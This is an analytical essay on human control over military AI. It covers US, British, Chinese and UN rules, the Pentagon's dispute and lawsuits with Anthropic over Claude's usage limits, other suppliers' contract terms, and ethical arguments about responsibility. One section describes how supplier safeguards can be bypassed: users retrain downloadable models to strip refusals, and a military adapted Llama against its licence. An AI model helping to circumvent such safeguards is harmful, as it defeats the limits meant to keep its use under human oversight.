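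On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone efforts (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A November memo describes its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and winning "the cost exchange" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The quoted mission concerns uncrewed systems rather than decision support and does not mention human judgement.

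Creating a new combatant command requires a statute, so Congress could attach conditions about human control. But according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass the legislation, so much of the work could go ahead without a vote on such conditions.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress could turn the directive's main requirement into law, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do so. It voted 18 to 9 to approve the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy bill, with a provision from Senator Mark Kelly intended to require "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Kelly voted against the bill because of its cost and what he called a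 lack of transparency.

Others share the credit. The Arms Control Association traces most of the committee's language to a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial portions from one that Kelly wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", as under the directive, but the committee spelled out what systems must provide:

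- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data
- a way to intervene or stop the system
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The bill would also write the existing senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work in realistic conditions. A proposal in the same year would have cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so it might have had few people to do the checks.

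O'Shaughnessy and Oyer seem to overstate the amendment's effect when they write that it would effectively override Trump's memorandum by blocking the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. A weapon could meet the requirement for "appropriate" judgement without a person approving each attack, as it can under the directive. The gain would be that a secretary could no longer drop the requirement by signing a new directive.

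The records of target selection would be the most useful part for decision support. With them, investigators of a strike like the one on the school in Minab could see which data had put a building on the target list. Whether they could demand Maven's records would depend on whether the final definitions covered advisory software or only weapons.

In the House, a draft from the Armed Services Committee included sections on updating policy for autonomous and AI-enabled systems, reporting AI incidents and deploying AI models rapidly. The previous year's act already requires a standard framework for assessing AI models in use at the Pentagon and a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The framework could cover the models behind decision support, but assessing a model is different from requiring a person to judge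 its output.

Negotiators from the House and Senate released a compromise text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 8 December 2026. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), the text came from the committee's own bill and the version that the House passed in July. Its titles on procurement and on research and testing include standards for autonomous defences against small drones and requirements for uncrewed ships, among other provisions on autonomy, but have no section on human judgement over force.

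This does not settle what happened to Kelly's provision. The House draft had placed its section on autonomous systems much later in the bill, under cyberspace matters, and a compromise could appear there or in another title. Whether the Senate's language on human responsibility and nuclear launch survived is therefore unconfirmed. When the text came out, Congress still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it before any of it became law.

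### Nuclear launch

Governments have committed most clearly to human control in the case of nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them. Few statements on military AI have had the support of two rival powers. But the statement is not a treaty. It provides for no inspections or penalties, and either government can abandon it without notice.

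The next month, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The policy also covers how weapons function and how crews confirm that an order is authentic. Only another act can repeal it, which makes it firmer than the Lima statement or any directive. But it is a declaration of policy with no stated penalty, and its wording is "should not" rather than "must not".

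The Senate committee's 2026 text would go further and ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The Arms Control Association also reports that members of both parties had sought the launch ban since 2023.

In nuclear launch, the requirement for a human decision also comes closest to being a fixed part of the system's design. American missile crews work in pairs, and neither officer can launch alone. Letting software launch the missiles would require new equipment as well as a new policy.

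These protections apply mainly to the decision and its execution, and much less to the advice behind the decision. If a president ordered a launch because of a false AI warning, a human would have made the decision and human crews would have carried it out, in line with both the Lima statement and the 2024 act. Some earlier commitments were broader. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" would cover early warning, and the framework Trump rescinded used similar language. The 2022 commitment is only political, and China and Russia did not join it.

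### Britain and China

Britain's rules cover more AI systems than the American directive does, but they are no harder to change. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean real-time supervision or limits that people set before the weapon is used. The ministry therefore accepts weapons that attack without a person approving each target. Under the 2022 wording, the government's 2013 promise of human control could allow such weapons.

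The ministry followed with JSP 936, its internal rulebook on dependable AI, in November 2024. The rulebook applies to AI throughout British defence, including decision support, and requires each defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. A headquarters that bought targeting software would have to assess the risks and give people clear responsibilities. The rules bind staff, but the ministry enforces them itself, with breaches initially an internal matter, and can revise them without a vote in Parliament.

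China has published its views mainly in papers for international meetings. A 2018 paper to the UN talks listed five features of the weapons China wanted to discuss. Such weapons are lethal, act without human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to go beyond what people expected. A weapon that lacks even one of these features falls outside the description, so adding an off switch would be enough to exclude it. In 2022 China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with much the same features and regulating the rest.

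A 2021 Chinese position paper on military AI calls more broadly for relevant weapon systems to remain under human control. It does not specify what an officer must be able to see or refuse when software recommends a target. China has not published a counterpart to Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936, so outsiders cannot tell who in its armed forces may waive human review, or what happens to someone who skips it. Its statements help show what it is willing to support in negotiations, but they are weak evidence of what its officers have to do.

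### The talks in Geneva

A treaty would bind several governments, and none of them could change it alone. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. Later drafts proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as open to interpretation as the equivalent American and British phrases.

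In November 2026 around 100 countries pushed to start negotiating a binding instrument. *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues, said the push "fell short". States settled for the two-year drafting mandate mentioned earlier. On 24 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future". He had wanted a treaty in place by the end of 2026.

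If states did adopt a protocol, it would be fairly hard to leave. A party would have to give a year's notice, and if it was at war when the year ended, it would remain bound until the fighting was over. But a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and the convention has no inspectors. Supporters could also go to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, 166 states voted there for further consultations on autonomous weapons and three voted against. A majority could write a treaty there, though probably without some of the states that build the most advanced weapons.

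None of this would do much for the officer at the targeting screen, because the talks still exclude software that waits for a person's approval. The Security Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, has a wider subject, so it could discuss decision support, but it cannot make rules.

Binding laws on civilian AI do not fill the gap either. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts those used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

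### Voluntary declarations

The international texts that deal most directly with decision support are voluntary. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, explicitly covers decision support systems. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. This provision addresses the problem of the 90-second review more directly than anything in the Geneva drafts. But it does not guarantee the officer time or evidence, and a state that ignores it faces only criticism.

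The text also became weaker before most states endorsed it. The first version, from February 2023, asked states to keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The version the United States opened for endorsement in November left this out.

Support for declarations on responsible military AI has fallen over a series of summits. At The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China supported a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint that included human control over nuclear decisions. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. States can sign such declarations easily and leave them without penalty, so the decline is a bad sign for a binding version.

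### From hardest to easiest to undo

The ranking below depends on how many separate bodies would have to agree to end a requirement and how long that would take. Humanitarian law ranks first, although whether it requires a human decision-maker is disputed. Outside the nuclear field, a government can, without its legislature's approval, drop any text in the table that mentions human oversight and covers decision support. If the Senate's language became law, it would rank beside the other US statutes. A Geneva protocol would rank just below humanitarian law for the states that joined it.

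| Instrument | Does it reach decision support? | Who can waive or end it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian law | Yes, because attackers' duties apply whatever tools they use | No commander can waive it. A state can leave Protocol I on a year's notice, but not during a war, and customary law still binds it | War crimes trials and claims against the state |
| US act on AI and nuclear weapons (2024) | Partly: it covers the authentication of orders but does not mention early warning | Congress, by a new act | No stated penalty |
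| US act on notice of waivers (fiscal year 2026) | No | Congress, by a new act | Pressure from Congress |
| Directive 3000.09 | Mostly no | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the secretary can replace the directive | Internal measures |
| British JSP 936 | Yes | The Ministry of Defence | Internal measures |
| Trump's 2026 memorandum | Yes, but it requires only monitoring and correction | The president, by signing another | Internal measures, or loss of contracts for suppliers |
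| US–China nuclear statement (2024) | No | Either government | Diplomatic protest |
| Chinese position papers | Mostly no | The Chinese government | Criticism |
| Voluntary declarations | Yes, in the 2023 US-led text | Any state, for itself | Criticism |

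## When the AI supplier sets the limit

Governments can rewrite most of their own rules on human control, but private companies supply much of their AI and can set conditions too. In 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its AI model Claude for two purposes. The department declared the company a security risk and replaced it.

### What Anthropic refused

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed uses including foreign intelligence analysis and support for offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

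In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" by automating both the choice of targets and the attack. He thought current models were not reliable enough to power them. He did not reject such weapons for good, and said they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

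He objected to mass surveillance more on principle. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in such surveillance, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed less about the weapons than about whether a supplier could write the prohibition into a contract. Parnell's wording was also narrower than Anthropic's, because people who choose the area and type of target beforehand are involved even if nobody approves the individual target.

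### From a deadline to a blacklist

Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

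Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the department and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and that week the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

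The designation rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and that its leadership had questioned a use of Claude during active operations.

Michael later said the first complaint concerned a December meeting at which Anthropic offered exceptions to its limits if the department called to ask for permission in real time. The second apparently concerned the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length.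 Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

If Michael described the December meeting correctly, the department had good reason to reject the offer, because a commander in combat cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. But an impractical offer is not evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage, and officials did not always act as if they feared it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

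McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that the military also kept using Claude inside Maven during the Iran war. The department was still using Anthropic's models in late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures that month and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would do so, and noted that the government now accepted that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. In her view, officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public.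 She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Its case fell under a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the law did not require a bad motive, and that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported.

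By then the department had nearly finished replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved to other models for the intelligence analysis it used to do with Claude in Maven (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, carried by Prensa Libre, 2026).

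On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request appears to have become public by early December. For now, both the exclusion under the 2018 law and Lin's ruling against the other designation stand.

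### What the refusal leaves open

Anthropic refused to supply Claude for weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop, but it did not refuse decision support. Amodei said Claude already did intelligence analysis and operational planning for the department, and he called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. These terms therefore allow software to find, rank and recommend targets if a person approves the strike. The officer with 90 seconds and a score of 0.9 could have been using Claude without breaching the contract.

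Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at the University of Aberdeen, criticises the refusal for this reason in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. She accepts that a limit on unsupervised weapons may be ethically valuable, but she thinks it suggests that a human authorising the attack is the central safeguard. The law requires people to judge the particular circumstances, but targeting software picks out the features it has learned to treat as relevant and gives the operator a finished target profile. In her view, the operator then lacks the context to make a legal assessment, so the approval is only nominal. She also thinks armies use the human approver to make AI targeting look more careful to the public than it is.

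This criticism exposes a gap in Amodei's reasoning. He opposes fully autonomous weapons because the models make mistakes and cannot be relied on to exercise judgement as trained troops do. Adding a human approver solves that problem only if the approver can catch the mistakes, but Anthropic's terms do not require the military to give approvers any evidence, time or training.

Villar goes too far, though, in treating software-generated target profiles as incompatible with meaningful judgement. An officer who can open recent images and the original reports from the profile regains much of the missing context. Villar would accept software that only displays information and leaves people to decide who may be a lawful target. In practice, the difference between the two kinds of software is small, because displaying only 40 of the 4,000 vehicles in an area is already a form of selection.

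### What other suppliers accept

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allows the system to be used for all lawful purposes, but states that it will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

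That condition makes the clause much weaker than the red line. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each target, so the clause by itself would not rule out every weapon that Anthropic refused to support. The contract also bars the system from making other high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules, but the system may still make recommendations on them.

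According to OpenAI, later changes in law or policy cannot loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed it. But the published text gives the directive's date only in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to department policy in general, so government lawyers could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

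OpenAI puts more weight on its technical arrangements. It provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and has security-cleared staff working with the department. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. Cloud-only access is an obstacle where an enemy jams communications, but a drone with a working data link could in principle receive its target from a distant data centre.

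Google signed a classified agreement in April. According to The Information, the contract says the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, explicitly including target selection, without "appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* adds that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Because the contract mentions target selection, it comes closer to addressing decision support than Anthropic's or OpenAI's prohibitions do. But it does not define "appropriate", and critics told Axios that such wording is not legally binding. Tom's Hardware reported that Google must also help change its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

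A company can also limit its role by not taking part. Google left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But such decisions can change with management's views. Google pulled out of Project Maven after employees protested, yet in 2026 it went ahead with the classified deal despite strong staff opposition, Fortune (2026) reported.

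Defence companies make similar promises about their own weapons. When the German firm Helsing announced its HX-2 attack drone in December 2024, it said a human operator would stay in or on the loop for all critical decisions. The words "or on" allow attacks that nobody has approved. Helsing's statement describes how the drone works, and it does not oblige an army that buys the drone to keep the operator there unless a contract repeats the commitment.

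### How far a supplier's control reaches

A supplier can restrict the use of its AI through contract terms, the model's training, filters, and monitoring, or by withdrawing the service. How well these measures work depends on who runs the model.

Lin's court called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the department's systems, it could not read users' requests, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov contained a monitor that scored requests for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. If a unit had connected Claude to an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would have found out only if someone told the company.

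Training has more reach because the model keeps what it learned wherever it runs. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The appeals court in Washington relied on this kind of influence in its reasoning. Anthropic had no remote "kill switch", but it shaped each new version, and the majority wrote that the department could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Lin gave more weight to the tests that the department and cloud providers run before they accept a version.

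But a model can only refuse uses it can recognise. A request to rank 40 vehicles by how likely they are to be rocket launchers gives the model the same input whether an officer will study the ranking or a program will send it straight to a drone.

Withdrawing a model from classified networks is slow. Anthropic could end its contract or withhold the next version, but it could not switch off the copies already in use. Scientific American reported that staff have to remove each connection separately and that the replacement needs security approval before it can run on a classified system. About seven months passed between Trump's order and the reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

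A supplier that publishes its model for download has the least control. Users can run it on their own machines and retrain it to remove refusals. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described adapting an early version of Meta's Llama model for intelligence work, although Meta's licence prohibited military uses.

| Means of control | Model delivered to a classified network, like Claude | Model the supplier hosts, as OpenAI describes | Downloadable model |
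|---|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Binding, but the supplier cannot see a breach | Binding, and the supplier may detect some breaches | Hard to enforce |
| Training | Lasts until a new version replaces the model | The supplier can change it with each version | Users can undo it |
| Filters and monitoring | No reports to the supplier and no power to block | The supplier runs and updates them | Only what the user chooses to run |
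| Withdrawal | Slow, through the contract or the next version | Fast, if the supplier can cut off access | Impossible for existing copies |

Anthropic's limit was therefore a contract term and a provisional policy. The company could have dropped it by signing a new contract, and the department avoided it by changing supplier. OpenAI's arrangement is partly built into the system's architecture. If the filters work as the company describes, a commander cannot switch them off during an operation. But OpenAI can change them on its own, and the department can connect another company's model to the same targeting software.

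Neither arrangement ensures real human judgement. OpenAI's filters may detect a forbidden request, but they cannot detect whether an officer opened the satellite image before she approved the strike. The software that assembles the file and sends the order has to check that. Palantir, which built Maven, is therefore in a better position than Anthropic or OpenAI to make the approval step meaningful, if the Pentagon wants it to.

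### Who should decide

The government argues that elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) says that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but he is concerned about the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern would apply to any limit, including ones that supporters of Anthropic might dislike, since a company that can forbid autonomous weapons could later forbid help to a particular ally.

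In Anthropic's defence, a company can ordinarily choose what it sells and on what terms. Anthropic stated its limits in advance and offered to help the department move to another supplier. It said the limits reflected what it knew about Claude's failures, which a buyer may not discover until it is too late. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The power a company gains from such a limit depends mostly on whether the government has alternatives. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and within months the department had agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic could therefore withhold its own product but could not stop the military from building autonomous weapons. The charge that a supplier holds a veto would be stronger if its model were far ahead of the rest, or if the military relied on it too heavily to replace it during a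 war. The department has been slow to stop using Claude, which suggests that such dependence is a real risk.

A government that wants a company to drop its limits can reasonably require "all lawful uses" as a condition of a contract and buy from whoever agrees. Hegseth's order went much further by telling military contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Henderson warned in her dissent that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic similarly argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress designed the law for other threats.

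The majority thought the secretary could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That reasoning justifies keeping Claude out of systems whose failure could kill people, but not banning a contractor's unrelated civilian business with Anthropic.

Punishing a supplier for setting limits also discourages companies from warning the military that their models are unfit for a particular use. The department needs those warnings because it has limited ability to test the models itself. Fortune (2026) reported that government lawyers at a July hearing described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not properly evaluate them. The lawyers meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but it applies equally to the models that replaced Claude, and any officer who has to approve a strike on those models'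 advice faces the same problem.

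## Arguments from responsibility, law and dignity

An officer who must approve strikes recommended by a model that nobody can properly evaluate might reasonably wonder why the army requires her approval. Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner all think people must keep control over such decisions on principle. The principles usually cited are responsibility, law, dignity and public acceptance.

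The arguments from responsibility, law and dignity could each support human control as either a fixed rule or a strong presumption. A fixed rule holds in every case, even when an army would gain by breaking it. A strong presumption gives way to a weighty enough reason, which might concern accuracy, speed or rivalry.

### Someone to answer for a death

If an army kills someone wrongfully, somebody has to answer for it. But people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could control and foresee. If software learned from data in ways that neither its programmers nor the commander could predict, perhaps nobody meets that condition. The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow raised this problem, now known as the responsibility gap, in the 2000s, and keeping a person in control is meant to prevent it.

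According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), the responsibility gap largely disappears once we remember that nothing would have happened if a commander had not chosen to activate the system, knowing that autonomous systems can make mistakes.

This is a good answer when a commander was careless, but it is less convincing when the commander tested the system, limited its use and had no warning of the particular error. A commander can know that one strike in 1,000 will go wrong without knowing which one. Wars without AI also produce deaths for which nobody is to blame, so the premise that "somebody has to answer" is too strong if it means that somebody must be guilty.

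A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's distinction between four responsibility gaps. In a culpability gap, nobody is to blame. In the two accountability gaps, moral and public, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody was in a position to prevent the harm. An accident can sometimes leave an army with nobody to blame, but the army has no similar excuse for failing to explain a death or for leaving nobody able to prevent it.

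Adding a human approver may fill these gaps only formally. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for people who, like the officer with 90 seconds, take the blame for a system they barely control. The term is borrowed from the part of a car that protects the driver in a crash, but here the person protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water level. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, although managers had ignored problems with the pipes for weeks and had let workers cut corners on valve tests. She accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects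 that the blame fell on people with limited knowledge and control rather than on those who had designed and run the plant.

The same could happen after a mistaken strike. If a court martial convicted whoever gave the final approval for the attack on the school in Minab, the databases would still be unconnected. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar shift in civilian life, where "human in the loop" arrangements move liability from AI suppliers to users. When a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, the blame falls on the nurse who failed to catch it.

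An experiment suggests that people in this position also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen always showed six actions, but the software allowed either all six or only four, two or one of them. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

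Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants could also reject every action, so those with only one were in effect approving or refusing a single recommendation, much like an officer at a targeting screen. They rarely refused, probably because refusing could not save the drone. An officer who refuses a strike usually prevents the immediate harm, so she may feel more responsible than the participants did.

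The one-action group also made the best decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the software's choice was right each time. Faas and colleagues therefore see a conflict between safety and responsibility. They also warn against "pseudo-choices", which designers could add to make an overseer feel responsible without giving them real influence.

In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the analyst Khyati Singh calls blaming the last operator "accountability by default". She proposes testing whether the operator can explain the recommendation, has time for a legal assessment and is free to dismiss even high-confidence advice. If the operator fails any of these tests because of how superiors arranged the work, those superiors should bear most of the responsibility.

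The responsibility argument supports a fixed rule that, for every strike, identifiable people can explain the decision and had the power to prevent it. It does not show that the person at the screen must always be one of them. It is also a reason not to rely on a nominal approval step, which is worse than having no approval step if it hides who had real control.

### Control before the attack

Nathan Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, accepts that every weapon should be under meaningful human control, but thinks people can exercise that control entirely before an attack. He calls the stricter demand for human control over each attack a "ban in disguise". In his view, it would also rule out missile defences that armies have used for decades and few people object to.

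Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration but cannot tell them from bulldozers. A commander can keep it away from farms and building sites, use it at night, limit its range and require several sensors to agree. If it still hits a bulldozer, he thinks the commander was in control and took a risk. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

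In this account, the control that matters is over the rules the weapon follows, not over each shot. Heather Roff, who helped develop the idea of meaningful human control, similarly describes the relevant control as "a set of processes and rules" rather than physical control over weapons, in remarks published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

Wood's idea of control is minimal, however. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. Control in this sense helps a court decide whom to convict, but it does not protect the people the bullets might hit. The tracking condition is stricter, and a blind shot fails it because the shot does not respond to whether anyone is below. Wood thinks that condition is too demanding.

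He also assumes that commanders act in good faith, because no rule would restrain those who do not. But a fixed design constraint is most useful for the many commanders who want to obey the law yet will still shorten a review or widen a target category when a war is going badly.

Wood is much more critical of decision support than of autonomous weapons. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, whose users adopt the machine's judgement instead of forming their own. He calls AI decision support the archetypal offloading system, even when people make every decision to strike. He argues that the software's output comes first and frames everything the user thinks afterwards, and that users who trust it more than themselves become mere parts of the system.

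Wood sees a difference in kind between how a commander controls the anti-tank weapon and how an officer controls the software by setting the criteria for target nominations, although the two may seem equivalent. Wood argues that whoever launches the weapon has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, while users of decision support become involved after the software has reached a result.

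This difference lies more in how people work than in the systems. A commander can accept a weapon's default settings without thinking, and an analyst can record her own assessment before she sees the software's. Wood concedes that design and training can prevent offloading. His argument is a good reason to have analysts record their own assessments first, but it does not show that decision support is always worse.

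### Judgements the law assigns to people

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in Geneva, argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions require qualitative judgements that depend on context. The law assigns these judgements to the people who plan and decide on attacks, so they need the training, information and time to make them. An officer who cannot test the software's output may be applying the law to a false picture of the situation.

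Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have met several conditions. These include that systems work at a speed and scale users can cope with, and that life-and-death decisions are not in practice automated. The word "basis" is open to dispute. It surely covers an approval that rests on an AI system's score of 0.9, but perhaps not a strike on a launcher that software flagged and an analyst then confirmed from new images.

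Some people with a military background also support human control. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major DiNapoli argues that the US Defense Department should adopt meaningful human control of AI. The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons wrote in April that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed", as quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

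The opposing view is that the law sets standards for attacks and leaves armies free to choose how to meet them, so if software helps an army hit the right targets and spare civilians, it should not matter how much of the work a person did. Wood notes that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to moral reasons. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* says that "meaningful human control" does not yet provide a clear and enforceable standard for autonomous weapons.

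But the law also judges attacks by what the attacker did and expected beforehand. A commander who destroys a building without checking what it is has broken the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, even if the building turns out to be an empty arms depot. An attack that kills a family may be lawful if the commander made every feasible check and nobody could have discovered that the family was there. Proportionality likewise depends on the harm the attacker expected. Human Rights Watch applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that using a system whose effects nobody can anticipate breaks the rules whether or not civilians come to harm.

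The opposing view is partly right. A person can verify a target with the help of a reliable instrument, and if software is the best means available, ignoring it might be a failure to take precautions. But if software estimates that a strike will kill four civilians, somebody still has to decide whether four deaths are excessive for destroying one rocket launcher. An army could set a limit in advance, which would be a human judgement of a kind, but four deaths might be excessive on a quiet day and not when the launcher is about to fire on a town.

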